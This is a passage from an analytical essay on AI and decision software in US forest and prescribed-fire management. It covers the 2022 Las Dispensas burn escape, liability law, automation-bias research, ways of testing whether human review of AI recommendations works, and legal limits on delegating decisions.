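The $400,000 does not account for the chance that the burn escapes. Suppose that chance is 0.2 percent for unit A, and an escape would cause $100 million of damage. The expected damage is then $200,000, which reduces the burn's net value to $200,000. Unit B, which is surrounded by ploughed fields, has a net value of $160,000, so the program ranks A first.

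If A's chance of escape is 0.3 percent, its net value drops to $100,000 and B ranks first. The order changes at 0.24 percent, so a burn boss's estimate of "two or three in a thousand" isn't precise enough to rank the units. The order also changes if the benefit at A lasts eight years instead of ten, which cuts A's net value to $120,000.

Official escape figures aren't precise enough either. The U.S. Forest Service's national review reported that 99.84 percent of the agency's roughly 4,500 burns a year go to plan. That leaves 0.16 percent, or about seven burns a year. The GAO's count of 43 escapes in 50,000 projects gives about 0.09 percent, or four a year. The two may cover different years or define an escape differently. For unit A, using one rate instead of the other changes the expected cost by about $74,000, nearly twice the gap between A and B.

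An agency could try to settle the matter by counting escapes. The number of burns it needs is roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 0.002 and p₁ is 0.003. The two constants limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent and give an 80 percent chance of detecting the higher rate. The answer is about 14,300 burns, in which the agency would expect 29 escapes at the lower rate and 43 at the higher. The whole Forest Service lights that many in a little over three years. A district that lights 20 a year would need about seven centuries.

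The ranking depends on the risk at unit A, which even the national total doesn't measure. The 43 escapes came from national forests in more than a dozen states, according to ABC News' *Review of prescribed fires finds gaps in key areas*, and a burn in flat southern pine is weak evidence about the risk on a steep slope in New Mexico. To compare two kinds of burn with escape rates of 0.2 and 0.3 percent, the agency would need about 39,000 burns of each kind.

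The cost of an escape is just as uncertain. If one escape in 50 caused $4 billion of damage and the rest caused none, the average would be $80 million, nearly all of unit A's assumed figure. If that one fire were left out of the data, the estimated average would be zero.

A manager can still use the ranking if it comes with the point at which the order changes. Here A and B are effectively tied, so it may be more useful to ask whether A can be made safer. Cutting A's chance of escape from 0.3 to 0.2 percent is worth $100,000, so spending $30,000 on extra crews would be well worthwhile if it achieved that.

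### The site at Las Dispensas

The Forest Service had a strong reason to burn at Las Dispensas, in the Santa Fe National Forest. About 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico, depend on Gallinas Creek for drinking water. In 2000, a wildfire that burned only a small part of the creek's watershed sent ash and sediment into the city's treatment works, 22 miles downstream. The official account of the escape, the US Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022), describes this history. Because the creek supplies drinking water, a successful burn there is more valuable and an escape more damaging.

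Officials who approved the project in 2006 treated escape as a key issue and chose to thin more of the forest before burning it. Nobody revisited their environmental assessment in the next 16 years. The burn units followed the edges of private property and wilderness, which limited the choice of fire lines. In 2019 the forest's staff drafted an addendum that would have put the lines on roads and ridges, where crews could hold a fire more easily, but it was still unfinished in June 2022.

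A machine-learning map might have helped the planners question those lines. The review team suggested that planners consider Potential Control Locations, a map on the Forest Service dashboard that shows where crews might stop a fire. For the 2022 season, its developers trained the model on fires from 2002 to 2021, and the model scored every place between 0 and 1. The scores are based on generally severe fire weather, so they aren't the chance of stopping a fire on a particular day. They also depend on fires still stopping where they used to, which is doubtful during a long drought.

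### What the planners calculated

A burn plan needs a prescription, the range of conditions in which the crew may light the fire. NWCG requires planners to consider fire behaviour outside the boundary as well as inside it. Planners may override a model where it is weak, but only if they justify doing so with evidence from research or real fires. They also rate the burn's complexity, which determines how qualified the burn boss must be. NWCG describes that rating as a subjective assessment by experienced burn bosses.

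The Las Dispensas planners used BehavePlus, a simulation program that calculates how fire spreads through standard types of fuel. They chose four types, covering fallen needles, branches and light logging debris. But thinning in 2008 had opened the canopy and let grass grow, and fire moves faster through grass. National fuel maps based on satellite data for 2014 showed the grass five years before the planners wrote the plan. In 2021, a contractor clearing the fire lines left heavier debris inside the unit. The district ranger approved the plan again that October with the same four fuel types.

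The planners also underestimated how many firefighters they needed. They calculated that a fire could advance 22.8 chains an hour (a chain is 66 feet) and asked for crews that could build fire line faster than that. But crews have to build line along both sides of an escaped fire. The planners didn't use BehavePlus's CONTAIN module, which accounts for this, even though their own documents said they should. Using CONTAIN, the US Forest Service reviewers found that crews would have needed to build 48 chains an hour even with the most optimistic settings, more than twice what the planners had assumed.

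Another qualified burn boss reviewed the plan in December 2019, praised parts of it, asked for no changes and didn't notice that the CONTAIN results were missing. The complexity analysis also contradicted itself, rating the probability of ignition outside the unit as low in one entry and moderate to high in another. The ranger therefore approved a burn whose paperwork wrongly indicated that the planners had reduced risks.

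Software could easily catch some of these errors. A fixed rule could reject any plan without CONTAIN results, and a language model might flag the contradictory entries for a person to resolve. Neither would have detected the contractor's debris unless somebody had recorded it. People could see the debris by walking the line. The day before the burn, crew members discussed whether it was too dense.

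### The signature and the two weeks after it

Under the plan template in NWCG (2021), the burn boss is supposed to tell the administrator if conditions change after the ignition authorisation is signed, and the two negotiate a new one if necessary. At Las Dispensas, the ranger and the burn boss signed an authorisation on 24 March 2022 that covered all of April. The crew lit the fire 13 days after the signing.

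Staff found that the average moisture in the needles of four kinds of conifer had fallen from 113 percent on 16 March to 94 percent on 3 April. Dry needles help a ground fire climb into the treetops. But the planners had asked for these samples without setting a limit, so the lower figure didn't require any response. Snow the weekend before the burn also gave people the impression that the fuel was moist, despite the drought.

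New Mexico's governor focused on the age of the burn plan, saying in *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn* (Office of the Governor of New Mexico, 2022) that she found it very difficult to understand how officials could keep re-approving it without adjusting for the latest drought. The Forest Service later called for one-day authorisations, which would make this harder because the ranger has to look at current conditions before signing.

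Software could add another safeguard by cancelling an authorisation whenever a reading crosses a limit. This is safer than letting it issue authorisations, because the ranger would still have to approve any new attempt. But people would need to decide which readings matter and set the limits, which the Las Dispensas planners hadn't done for needle moisture.

### The day of the burn

Before lighting anything, the burn boss has to compare the plan's limits with the forecast and the conditions on site. Software can do that. The plan for the Las Dispensas burn set a minimum humidity of 12 percent, and the forecast for 6 April gave a low of 9 to 13 percent. A program that blocked any burn whose forecast range crossed a limit would have stopped this one that morning.

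A program that waited for readings from the site would have done much worse. The lookout measured humidity with an electronic handheld meter. The US Forest Service reviewers later recalculated it from the temperatures in the lookout's notes:

| Time | Meter | Recalculated | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 30% | 30% | Crews getting ready for the test fire |
| 12:00 | 25% | 24% | Test fire burning |
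| 13:00 | 22% | 11% | A second group starting to light |
| 14:00 | 23% | 23% | One small spot fire so far |
| 15:00 | 18% | 13% | Crews around a quarter-acre spot fire |
| 16:00 | 10% | 6% | Many spot fires, ignition stopped |

A spot fire is a new fire that starts when embers land outside the line. At 13:00, a program connected to the meter would have shown a comfortable margin, though the air may already have been too dry. It would not have shown a breach until 16:00, after the crew had stopped lighting. The reviewers couldn't find the cause of the discrepancy.

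Other inputs were just as bad. The most suitable weather station was out of service, and the next one was on the far side of a major ridge. The requests for a local forecast contained wrong dates and described a burn of 1,204 acres instead of about 150. O'Hara's warning about worn sensors on firefighting aircraft applies equally to this burn in New Mexico, though the crew could at least check their instruments by watching the fire.

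But the crew drew the wrong conclusion from the test fire. NWCG wants a test fire to be in a place that is both representative and easy to control, and those aims can conflict. The crew chose a ridge with thin fuel because they could easily put the fire out there. Even so, individual trees went up in flames. The burn boss declared the test successful after an hour, and the crew then took the fire downhill into the contractor's debris. A larger spot fire broke out at about 14:26. The crew stopped lighting, contained it, started lighting again at about 15:45 and stopped for good ten minutes later. By then they couldn't contain all the new spot fires, and the backup crews were at a training exercise in Taos.

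The staff were under pressure because a government shutdown, a court order protecting the Mexican spotted owl and the pandemic had put the district behind schedule. Some of the crew thought the dry conditions made the burn riskier but accepted the assignment anyway. A program wouldn't have felt that pressure, but an agency can build the same pressure into software by setting it to maximise the number of acres burned. In 2022 the Forest Service was aiming to treat 20 million acres over ten years.

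Someone also has to decide when a burn is out. The Calf Canyon Fire, which merged with Hermits Peak, began as a pile burn in January. Crews had stopped monitoring it because they thought it was out, according to El Defensor Chieftain. Sensors are well suited to finding leftover heat, because a false alarm usually leads to nothing more than a site visit. In AFAC's *Perspectives from the sector* (2026), the council's burning strategist, Trevor Howard, describes a remotely controlled robotic snake that could patrol the edge of a burn at night, find hot spots and apply water. He thinks AI is likely to bring the next revolution in planning and monitoring burns, if people can combine it with weather models, fuel data and the way agencies work. He still calls fire management "primarily a people business".

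### How crews' choices shape the results

Crews influence both whether a fire starts and how it burns. In *The hidden variable*, Domènech, Castellnou and colleagues (2025) studied 16 burn sites in northern and central California. On average, the burns removed 60 percent of the fuel. They removed 65 percent of the coarse fuel, which smoulders after the flames have passed, but only 49 percent of the fine fuel, which carries the fire forward.

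The height of the lowest branches accounted for between 37% and 86% of the variation in how high needles were scorched (R² of 0.37 to 0.86). Domènech and colleagues suggest that crews use the lowest branches as a visual guide and keep the flames low enough to spare the treetops. The way people measure scorch could explain part of the relationship, because trees have no needles below their lowest branches and needle scorch must therefore start at least that high.

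In separate evidence from the moisture data, live fuel tended to be wetter when dead fuel was drier across the seasons, and vice versa. This suggests that crews picked days when the two balanced out and they could control the fire. The researchers conclude that this caution often keeps results within a conservative range and may make burns less effective. A placement model that ignores this caution will overstate the benefits. If crews achieve only 80 percent of the assumed reduction in losses at unit A, its net value falls to $120,000 and unit B ranks first.

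Crews' caution also makes it harder to train a machine-learning model to make the go/no-go decision. The records of past burns cover only days when an experienced person agreed to light the fire and then managed it. The Las Dispensas team, for example, had called off burning in March because of strong wind and wet fuel. The low escape rate partly reflects such decisions, so it can't show how often fires would escape if software chose the days.

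### What the Forest Service changed

The US Forest Service reviewers found every applicable part of the Las Dispensas plan consistent with policy and concluded that the crew had followed it. They also found that humidity had been below the plan's minimum for at least an hour, and that nobody had switched to half-hourly weather readings when the plan called for them. These lapses are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the crew followed the plan, except by pointing to the crew's belief that it was within the limits. The agency's chief commissioned the review, and an outside body might have weighed the findings differently.

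The reviewers recommended that burn plans be required to use spatial fire models. These models show how fire would move across a mapped landscape, whereas the planners had calculated its behaviour for one fuel type at a time. The reviewers also wanted a portable weather station in every district. On days when conditions passed set thresholds, a local team would have to ask a forest supervisor or regional forester for permission to light. This resembles Sweden's screening of logging notices, except that a burn boss and a ranger would still examine the burns that the rule didn't select.

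The U.S. Forest Service chief planned a 90-day national pause on burning, but it lasted nearly four months, according to Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires*. Before burning could resume, forest supervisors had to review the findings with the employees involved, El Defensor Chieftain reported. The agency also wanted decision-makers to help decide in real time whether a burn should go ahead.

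The interagency standards have changed less. The current edition was published in May 2022, a month before the Las Dispensas review. In it, NWCG leaves planners to match their modelling to the size and complexity of the burn, and says only that spatial models may be needed. The Forest Service can set stricter rules for itself, but it would need people to run the models. Its reviewers found that very few specialists could do this analysis, and that their number was falling. The Durango Herald also lists insufficient staff and inaccurate burn plans among the factors common to the 43 earlier escapes.

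### Liability for following or rejecting advice

On 7 January 2026, a prescribed burn at a national wildlife refuge in Texas spread to about 95 acres of private land, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Bahia Grande Unit 10 Declared Wildfire 2026* (2026). Whether a landowner can recover losses from such a fire depends first on the state's standard of liability.

Under strict liability, the person who lit the fire pays for the damage however careful they were, while under ordinary negligence they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Florida and Georgia protect burners who meet the state's requirements unless they were grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than ordinary negligence requires. A burn boss who overlooked one software warning might be negligent but not grossly negligent, so the same mistake could lead to compensation in one state and none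 in another.

The Federal Tort Claims Act further limits claims over federal burns. It lets people sue the United States for an employee's negligence if a private person would be liable under state law, but it doesn't allow strict liability. Because the government is the defendant, a burn boss who was doing their job doesn't normally pay damages. The Act's discretionary-function exception also blocks claims over certain official choices, even bad ones.

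In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court set out two questions for applying the exception. A judge first asks whether the official had a choice. If a binding rule specified what to do and the official broke it, the exception doesn't apply. If there was a choice, the judge asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Court added that the choice only has to be open to such weighing, even if the official didn't actually do it.

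Choosing unit A over unit B would probably qualify, because it involves money, homes and wildlife. Lighting a fire outside the prescription probably wouldn't, since NWCG requires a burn to conform to its plan. Many choices, such as how many engines to bring, are less clear, and the wording of the rules can decide them. NWCG uses "must" for what is compulsory, "should" for what is required unless there is a good reason to depart from it, and "consider" for what is optional. It says a test fire "should" be in a representative place, so the government could argue that the Las Dispensas crew had a choice.

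The same distinctions would apply to a system's advice. Suppose a program had warned the ranger on 6 April that humidity might fall below the limit. If she was free to reject the warning and did, it would be strong evidence of negligence, but the government could still claim the exception. If she followed advice to burn, she would need to have relied on it reasonably, which would be difficult if she knew the weather station was broken. Under *Gaubert*, though, the exception might protect her decision even if she had accepted the program's answer without thinking.

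If agency rules required her to consult the program and she didn't, the exception would probably not cover that failure. If the rules required her to obey the program, she would break them by rejecting its advice, but following it would probably protect the government. Under *Gaubert*, an employee who obeys a binding rule counts as carrying out the policy behind it. An agency could therefore reduce its legal risk by requiring burn bosses to follow a system's advice, even if their own judgment was better. A landowner could challenge the decision to adopt the system, but that may be a protected policy choice too. The Act also doesn't make the government liable for a contractor's negligence, so a fault in a vendor's model might require a separate claim against the vendor.

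No reported court decision seems to involve an escaped burn that an AI system recommended, so it is uncertain how judges would treat one. The incentives for officials are clearer. A ranger who ignores a warning and loses control of the fire will have to explain in court why she ignored it. If she rejects advice to burn and a wildfire destroys the valley five years later, probably nobody will sue her. Written advice, good or bad, could therefore make officials even more cautious about burning.

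In September 2022, Congress passed the Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon Fire Assistance Act, which lets many victims of the Hermits Peak and Calf Canyon fires claim compensation from the Federal Emergency Management Agency without proving negligence. The fires burned 903 structures, according to Wildfire Today. By the end of that year, Congress had set aside nearly $4 billion, so federal taxpayers are paying for the damage. People who accept a final payment give up their right to sue the government over the same losses. This spares them a lawsuit they might well lose, but they also lose the chance to have a judge examine why the crew started lighting again at 15:45.

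## Checking that human review changes decisions

A signature on a permit doesn't show who made the decision. Suppose a program recommends approving a timber harvest and an official signs the permit. She may have studied the stand and agreed with the recommendation. She may have accepted it without reading the file, in which case the software in effect decided. Or she may have made up her mind a week earlier and run the program only because the rules required it, in which case she didn't use its advice. The record looks the same in all three cases.

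### What fire managers do with the advice

When a wildfire outgrows the first response, US federal policy requires managers to complete a decision in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS). The web program combines maps, fire-behaviour models and risk ratings, and suggests what level of management team a fire needs. Its designers meant it to guide managers in comparing alternatives. *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) for full suppression* (Fillmore, 2023) reports 46 interviews with Forest Service employees in the Southwest who had WFDSS accounts. These employees mostly used the system to share information and document decisions.

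Experienced managers were open about "gaming" the program so that it matched their own judgement. Managers departed from its ratings most often when a fire fell on the border between two levels. Some worried that if they overrode a recommendation and the fire went badly, someone would trace the outcome back to them. One administrator had seen colleagues stressed by having to defend a different choice, but didn't share the feeling: "I'm a selector of information and we make our own decisions." Whether the program constrains managers can therefore depend on how confident they are.

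The administrator who approves a WFDSS decision may also know little about what went into it. Small groups usually prepare the document, and a shrinking pool of skilled "drivers" enters the data. Local map layers, such as those for archaeological sites and sensitive species, were often out of date. One user asked who had loaded the layers and was told only that it was the regional office or Washington.

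Other studies found much the same. For *Wildfire decision support tools*, Rapp (2020) interviewed 27 fire managers and fire-weather professionals across the United States and concluded that the models "do not dictate decisions". For *A Qualitative Study on the US Forest Service's Risk Management Assistance Efforts*, Schultz, Miller and colleagues (2021) spoke to 16 line officers who had received help from teams of risk analysts during fires in 2017 and 2018. Most described the analysis as support for decisions they had already made. One called the visiting team "an insurance policy". Some teams arrived after the officer had entered a decision in WFDSS.

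The help did make the officers compare what was at risk under different strategies, and they could explain their reasoning more clearly to colleagues and partners. That is useful for accountability even if the decision stays the same. But a record is misleading if it presents evidence that arrived after a decision as the reason for it.

*Wildfire decision support tools* (Rapp, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how people use such tools, nearly all from the United States. Managers used the tools to make decisions, for example by setting objectives and weighing the consequences of different actions, but also to confirm what they already believed and to document what they had already chosen. Confirmation can be worthwhile, as when a manager tests a plan against several "what-if" fires, but it can also be confirmation bias. Users of one planning tool said it highlighted places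 they already wanted to treat and gave them a framework to justify treating them.

The review covers only qualitative studies, so it can't measure how often a tool changed a decision. Most of the papers had no standard for judging whether a tool was effective. Rapp and colleagues warn against using managers' confidence as a substitute, because managers can feel more confident in a decision that is no better.

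### An app that moved some tree planting

Forest officials in Himachal Pradesh, a state in northern India, changed some planting decisions after using an app. *Planting trees at the right places* (Rana and Varshney, 2020) describes the app, which divides the state into squares of about seven hectares and scores each one from 0 to 100 on its suitability for growing trees. Rules drawn from forestry knowledge supply 90 percent of the score, and a machine-learning model of past tree loss supplies the other 10 percent. The researchers phoned a random sample of 30 of the app's 201 users. Of these, 26 agreed with its recommendations, and officials at 11 sites moved their planting to a new location because of its assessment.

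This is better evidence of influence than a manager's statement that a tool was useful, but no comparison group planned its planting without the app, so some of the sites might have moved anyway. The app also sends photographs and site details to senior officers, which gives a junior forest guard a reason to follow it. Nobody yet knew whether the new sites were better, because the trees would take years to grow.

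The officials who disagreed may have been right. One guard complained that the app favoured places that already had good tree cover and rejected a pine plantation that had burned. The published scoring rules support him, since up to 50 points depend on how much open or moderately dense forest already stands in the square. Rana and Varshney chose this rule because trees often won't grow on land that has been bare for a long time. But a stand that has just burned can lose the same points, even though trees grew there before. An agency that took 26 agreements out of 30 as a measure of accuracy would miss this.

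Many officials kept planting in poor places. Of 1,546 sites planted in the 2020 monsoon, the app rated 1,019 as low suitability or largely unsuitable. Some officials had finished planting before the app came out. Others had to plant a fixed area to meet targets, so they couldn't follow the app's advice when it showed nowhere good to plant. The app rated less than 2 percent of the state as highly suitable.

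### How a planning model could set the logging level

The fire managers generally made the decisions themselves, with software as support. In national forest planning in the 1980s, software was more likely to make the decisions. A 1976 law required a management plan for every national forest, and the Forest Service placed analysts in nearly all of its 121 forest headquarters to run large optimisation models, according to *National Forest Planning is Promoting US Forest Service Acceptance of Operations Research*. Kent, Bare and colleagues (1991) examined the agency's experience with the main model, FORPLAN, in *Natural Resource Land Management Planning Using Large-Scale Linear Programs*.

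FORPLAN used linear programming. In a typical run, planners divided a forest into areas and listed the treatments each could receive. The program then calculated xᵢⱼ, the number of acres of area i to put under treatment j. It maximised the total value, Σvᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, without using more land than each area contained. Another constraint, hₜ ≤ hₜ₊₁, prevented the harvest in any period from exceeding the harvest in the next, so that the forest wouldn't run short of timber later.

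One result was the allowable sale quantity, the amount of timber that a forest may sell over the life of its plan. *Allowable Sale Quantity (ASQ) of Timber as a Focal Point* (Brown, O'Laughlin and Harris, 1993) explains the basic calculation, which divides the standing volume of timber by the rotation, the number of years a new stand needs before it can be cut. A forest with 100 million board feet and a 50-year rotation can sell 2 million board feet a year.

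This figure depends heavily on assumptions about future growth. If planners expect thinning and replanting to shorten the rotation to 40 years, the forest can sell 2.5 million board feet a year, 25 percent more, because of growth that hasn't happened yet. If Congress then doesn't fund the thinning, the forest will have sold 25 million board feet after ten years instead of 20 million. The remaining 75 million must last another 40 years, so sales drop to about 1.9 million a year. The law allowed planners to count on such growth, but required them to lower the harvest at the end of the planning period if the work hadn't been done, by which time the extra trees would already have been cut.

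An official could approve the plan without considering that assumption. Brown and colleagues write that the content of national forest planning seemed to have been "reduced to a single number", which planners' data and models could estimate only imprecisely.

People then disagreed about what the number required. The Forest Service generally treated it as a ceiling, and a federal court in Georgia agreed in 1991. Thomas Lundquist, a lawyer for the forest products industry, argued that the agency had a duty to offer the full amount. If the number is a ceiling, a forest supervisor can sell less when a woodpecker needs the trees, but under Lundquist's reading she must offer the full amount the model estimated. Congress also set timber targets through the budget, and even field employees were often unclear about how these differed from the figure in the plan, so a supervisor who lawfully sold less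 could easily look as if she were failing.

*Analytical Tools and Information* (Hoekstra, Alward and colleagues, 1990), part of the Forest Service's own review, found the basic analysis sound but the systems often difficult to understand, and reported a lack of confidence in the data. At least 12 of the 40 regional and forest planners who replied had been unable to handle at least one of seven required decisions satisfactorily, partly because the first version of FORPLAN represented location poorly. A total for the whole forest may look reasonable even when nobody has worked out which hillsides it would come from.

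Hoekstra and colleagues also found that the regulations omitted a requirement of the 1976 law, which told planners to determine whether clear-cutting was the best method. Few planners mentioned this question, and the plans didn't deal with it adequately. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only a model's answers won't notice that a required question was never put to the model.

None of this measures how often officials changed FORPLAN's figure before they signed. Middle managers had come to accept the models as valuable aids, which could mean that the models were good, that managers had stopped questioning them, or both. An agency that wants to know how often this happens can record the model's original figure, the figure in the approved plan and the amount it sold.

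### What experiments show about human review

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one and made both kinds of error, even though the other instruments were accurate. An official reviewing a permit makes an error of omission if she doesn't look for a stream because the program didn't flag one.

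Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies that gave people some part in overseeing government software. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting blame to the person reviewing it. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before relying on it.

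The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could compare results from different tasks.

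On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks such as writing. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's advice.

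These experiments predate current AI systems, and many tested brief tasks unlike a forester's work. If a system has since become better than people at a task, it now belongs to the group where human involvement tended to reduce accuracy. The results give less reason to oppose review by an official who has walked the site and knows something that isn't in the records.

A more recent experiment suggests that the design of the review matters too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025) reports on 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. These results support the older findings about automation bias. They are also a warning for the many agencies that ask for an explanation only when an official disagrees with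 the system, since this too makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

### When review has helped

Human reviewers can catch a system's mistakes, as a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

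These workers made such decisions every day and had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. A permit official with a recent site report is in a similar position, but an official who sees only the map the program used is not.

Asking people to think before they see the AI's answer can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this, including having people make their own decision first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did, but people liked the most effective designs least. An agency that chooses its review screen based on staff preference may therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

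### A review that gives the person a chance to decide

The reviewer should read the application and the evidence and record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. O'Hara's proposal for comparing independent human judgements with AI advice uses the same idea. For a felling notice, the answer could be as short as "refuse, because the cut is too close to the nest". If this takes too long to do for every case, the agency can do it for a random sample.

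A provisional answer protects against deferring to the system, but not against using a tool to confirm a choice already made, a habit the wildfire studies found. The reviewer should therefore also explain why she kept her answer when the system disagreed. If her provisional answer differs from the system's in 100 cases and she switches to the system's answer in 98, the system is close to making those decisions. If she switches in two, its advice has almost no effect. The agency would then know how much the system influences decisions, though either pattern could be right, depending on whether the reviewer or the system is more often correct.

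The screen should also show what information the system lacks. A nest map with no nests near the cut may mean surveyors looked and found none, or that nobody looked. The reviewer needs the date and extent of the last survey, and a list of relevant facts the system didn't use. For a burn, she would need to know, before reading the humidity forecast, that the nearest weather station was out of service.

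A permit official needs enough time to check the software's recommendation and the authority to reject it. If her manager counts completed files, she has little freedom to investigate, because every site visit lowers her total. Her agency can leave difficult cases out of that count and let her pause the deadline while she waits for a survey. If nobody has time to investigate, the agency should admit that the software is making the decisions.

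Reviewers should give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it. If only an override requires an explanation, agreeing is the quickest way to finish a case. The reason for accepting should name something the reviewer checked, for example "May 2026 survey found no nests within 500 metres". A ticked box marked "I have considered the recommendation" doesn't show what the reviewer checked. Auditors can sample the written reasons and confirm that the evidence they cite exists.

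### Testing reviewers with known errors

An agency can measure how well review works by putting wrong recommendations into the reviewers' ordinary queue and counting how many they catch. Suppose they catch 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. If the system errs in 200 of 10,000 real cases, and reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, review reduces the number of errors to 120.

The result is approximate because it comes from only 50 errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 26 to 55 percent, so the error rate after review could be between 0.9 and 1.5 percent. Even this rough estimate is far better than assuming that review halves the errors, as the earlier cost example did.

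The kind of error matters as much as the number. Suppose 25 of the planted errors are visible in the file, such as a boundary that crosses a reserve, and reviewers catch 18 of them. Reviewers can find the other 25, such as a nest missing from the map, only by looking beyond the file, and they catch two. The total is still 20 out of 50. But if four-fifths of the system's real errors are the second kind, reviewers will catch only about 21 percent of all real errors, and the error rate after review will be nearly 1.6 percent. The agency should plant errors that resemble past failures.

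The planted errors should also be rare. People who search for something uncommon tend to miss more of it, so a test in which every fifth case is wrong will make reviewers look better than they are. Adding 50 errors to 2,500 ordinary cases would roughly double a 2 percent error rate, which is a reasonable compromise. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. If the agency punishes reviewers for missed errors, they may start rejecting anything that looks slightly odd.

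An agency that plants false recommendations to test its reviewers should make sure that none is carried out. A permit office can hold every test case until someone has removed the false recommendation. For burns, the agency should use paper exercises and simulations. It could give reviewers an old burn plan with a required calculation missing, an omission that a qualified reviewer missed at Las Dispensas.

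The agency can also test directly whether the recommendation affects the decision. It gives the same practice file to two randomly chosen groups of officials, and tells the first that the system recommends approval and the second that it recommends refusal. If 80 percent of the first group approve and 30 percent of the second do, the recommendation has changed the approval rate by 50 percentage points. If the rates are the same, it had no measurable effect on that file.

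### Why an override rate proves little

Reviewers can also reject correct recommendations. In the example with 10,000 cases, they removed 80 of the system's 200 errors. If they also wrongly overrode 1 percent of the 9,800 correct recommendations, they would add 98 errors. The total would then be 218, compared with 200 without review.

An override rate counts both helpful and harmful changes. In each of the invented offices below, the system makes 200 errors in 10,000 recommendations, and reviewers override 180 recommendations, a rate of 1.8 percent. In these examples, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

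| Office | Overrides that fix an error | Overrides that create one | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with fresh site reports | 160 | 20 | 60 |
| Reviewers with the system's own map | 80 | 100 | 220 |
| Reviewers who override at random | 4 | 176 | 372 |

A manager who saw only the override rate would think the three offices were equally good. Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, since reviewers could meet it most easily by rejecting cases at random. A rate near zero is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

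To tell the difference, the agency has to inspect a random sample of both accepted and overridden cases and determine which decisions were correct. It should also record every change made to the inputs after the system's first recommendation. A manager who adjusts the risk ratings until WFDSS recommends the team she wanted has overridden the system, but the final record shows that she accepted its recommendation.

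## What an accountable agency must record, explain and answer for

An agency needs the legal power to hand a decision to an AI system. Without it, the agency can lose in court even if it has tested its reviewers thoroughly. It also has to approve the particular system, explain the results to people who object, and decide who will answer for mistakes.

### Whether the office may delegate at all

A statute usually gives a power to a named office-holder, such as the Secretary of Agriculture, who passes it down to the ranger who signs the decision. US courts generally let officials delegate to their own subordinates but are stricter about delegation to outsiders. A program supplied by a company isn't clearly a subordinate or an outsider.

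The closest US precedent is *National Park and Conservation Ass'n v. Stanton*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1999. It concerned the Niobrara, a Nebraska river that runs largely through private land. Congress had told the Secretary of the Interior to administer it as a national scenic river. The National Park Service, part of the Secretary's department, handed management to a 15-member local council on which it kept one vote. The council took over law enforcement, roads and monitoring of the river. A year and a half later, the council hadn't hired any employees, and visitors complained of erosion, overcrowding and pit toilets polluting the water.

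The court said that a federal agency may delegate to a private party if the agency keeps "final reviewing authority". The Park Service had kept only the power to end its agreement with the council on 60 days' notice. Judge Kessler called this a draconian remedy that the Service was unlikely to use, since it claimed that it couldn't manage the river without local support. The Service had no power to review the council's decisions before they took effect, veto those that broke the management plan, or control the council's money.

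An agency is in a similar position if it can stop a wrongful logging permit only by switching off the whole permit system, which officials would hesitate to do with thousands of owners waiting. To pass the court's test comfortably, the agency would need to be able to see an individual permit decision before felling starts and reverse it without stopping the other permits.

The ruling doesn't fully apply to software. The judge also objected that local business and landowning interests dominated the council, and that the council didn't have to follow federal laws on public notice, environmental review and freedom of information. A program has no business or land interests of its own, and an agency that runs its own program must still obey those laws. If the agency also wrote the program's rules, using it looks more like deciding in advance than delegating. A vendor's system is closer to the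 Niobrara council, especially if the vendor sets the thresholds, keeps them secret and also sells to logging companies.

A federal appeals court took the reasoning further in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a case about telephone regulation. It presumed that outsiders can't exercise an agency's power unless Congress clearly allows it, but accepted that they may gather facts and give advice, as long as the agency doesn't rubber-stamp it. This rule would permit decision support in principle, but perhaps not for an office whose reviewers almost never look past the recommendation.

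No US court seems to have applied this doctrine to a permit issued by software. An agency that wants more certainty can ask the legislature for express permission to automate decisions, which Swedish authorities already have.

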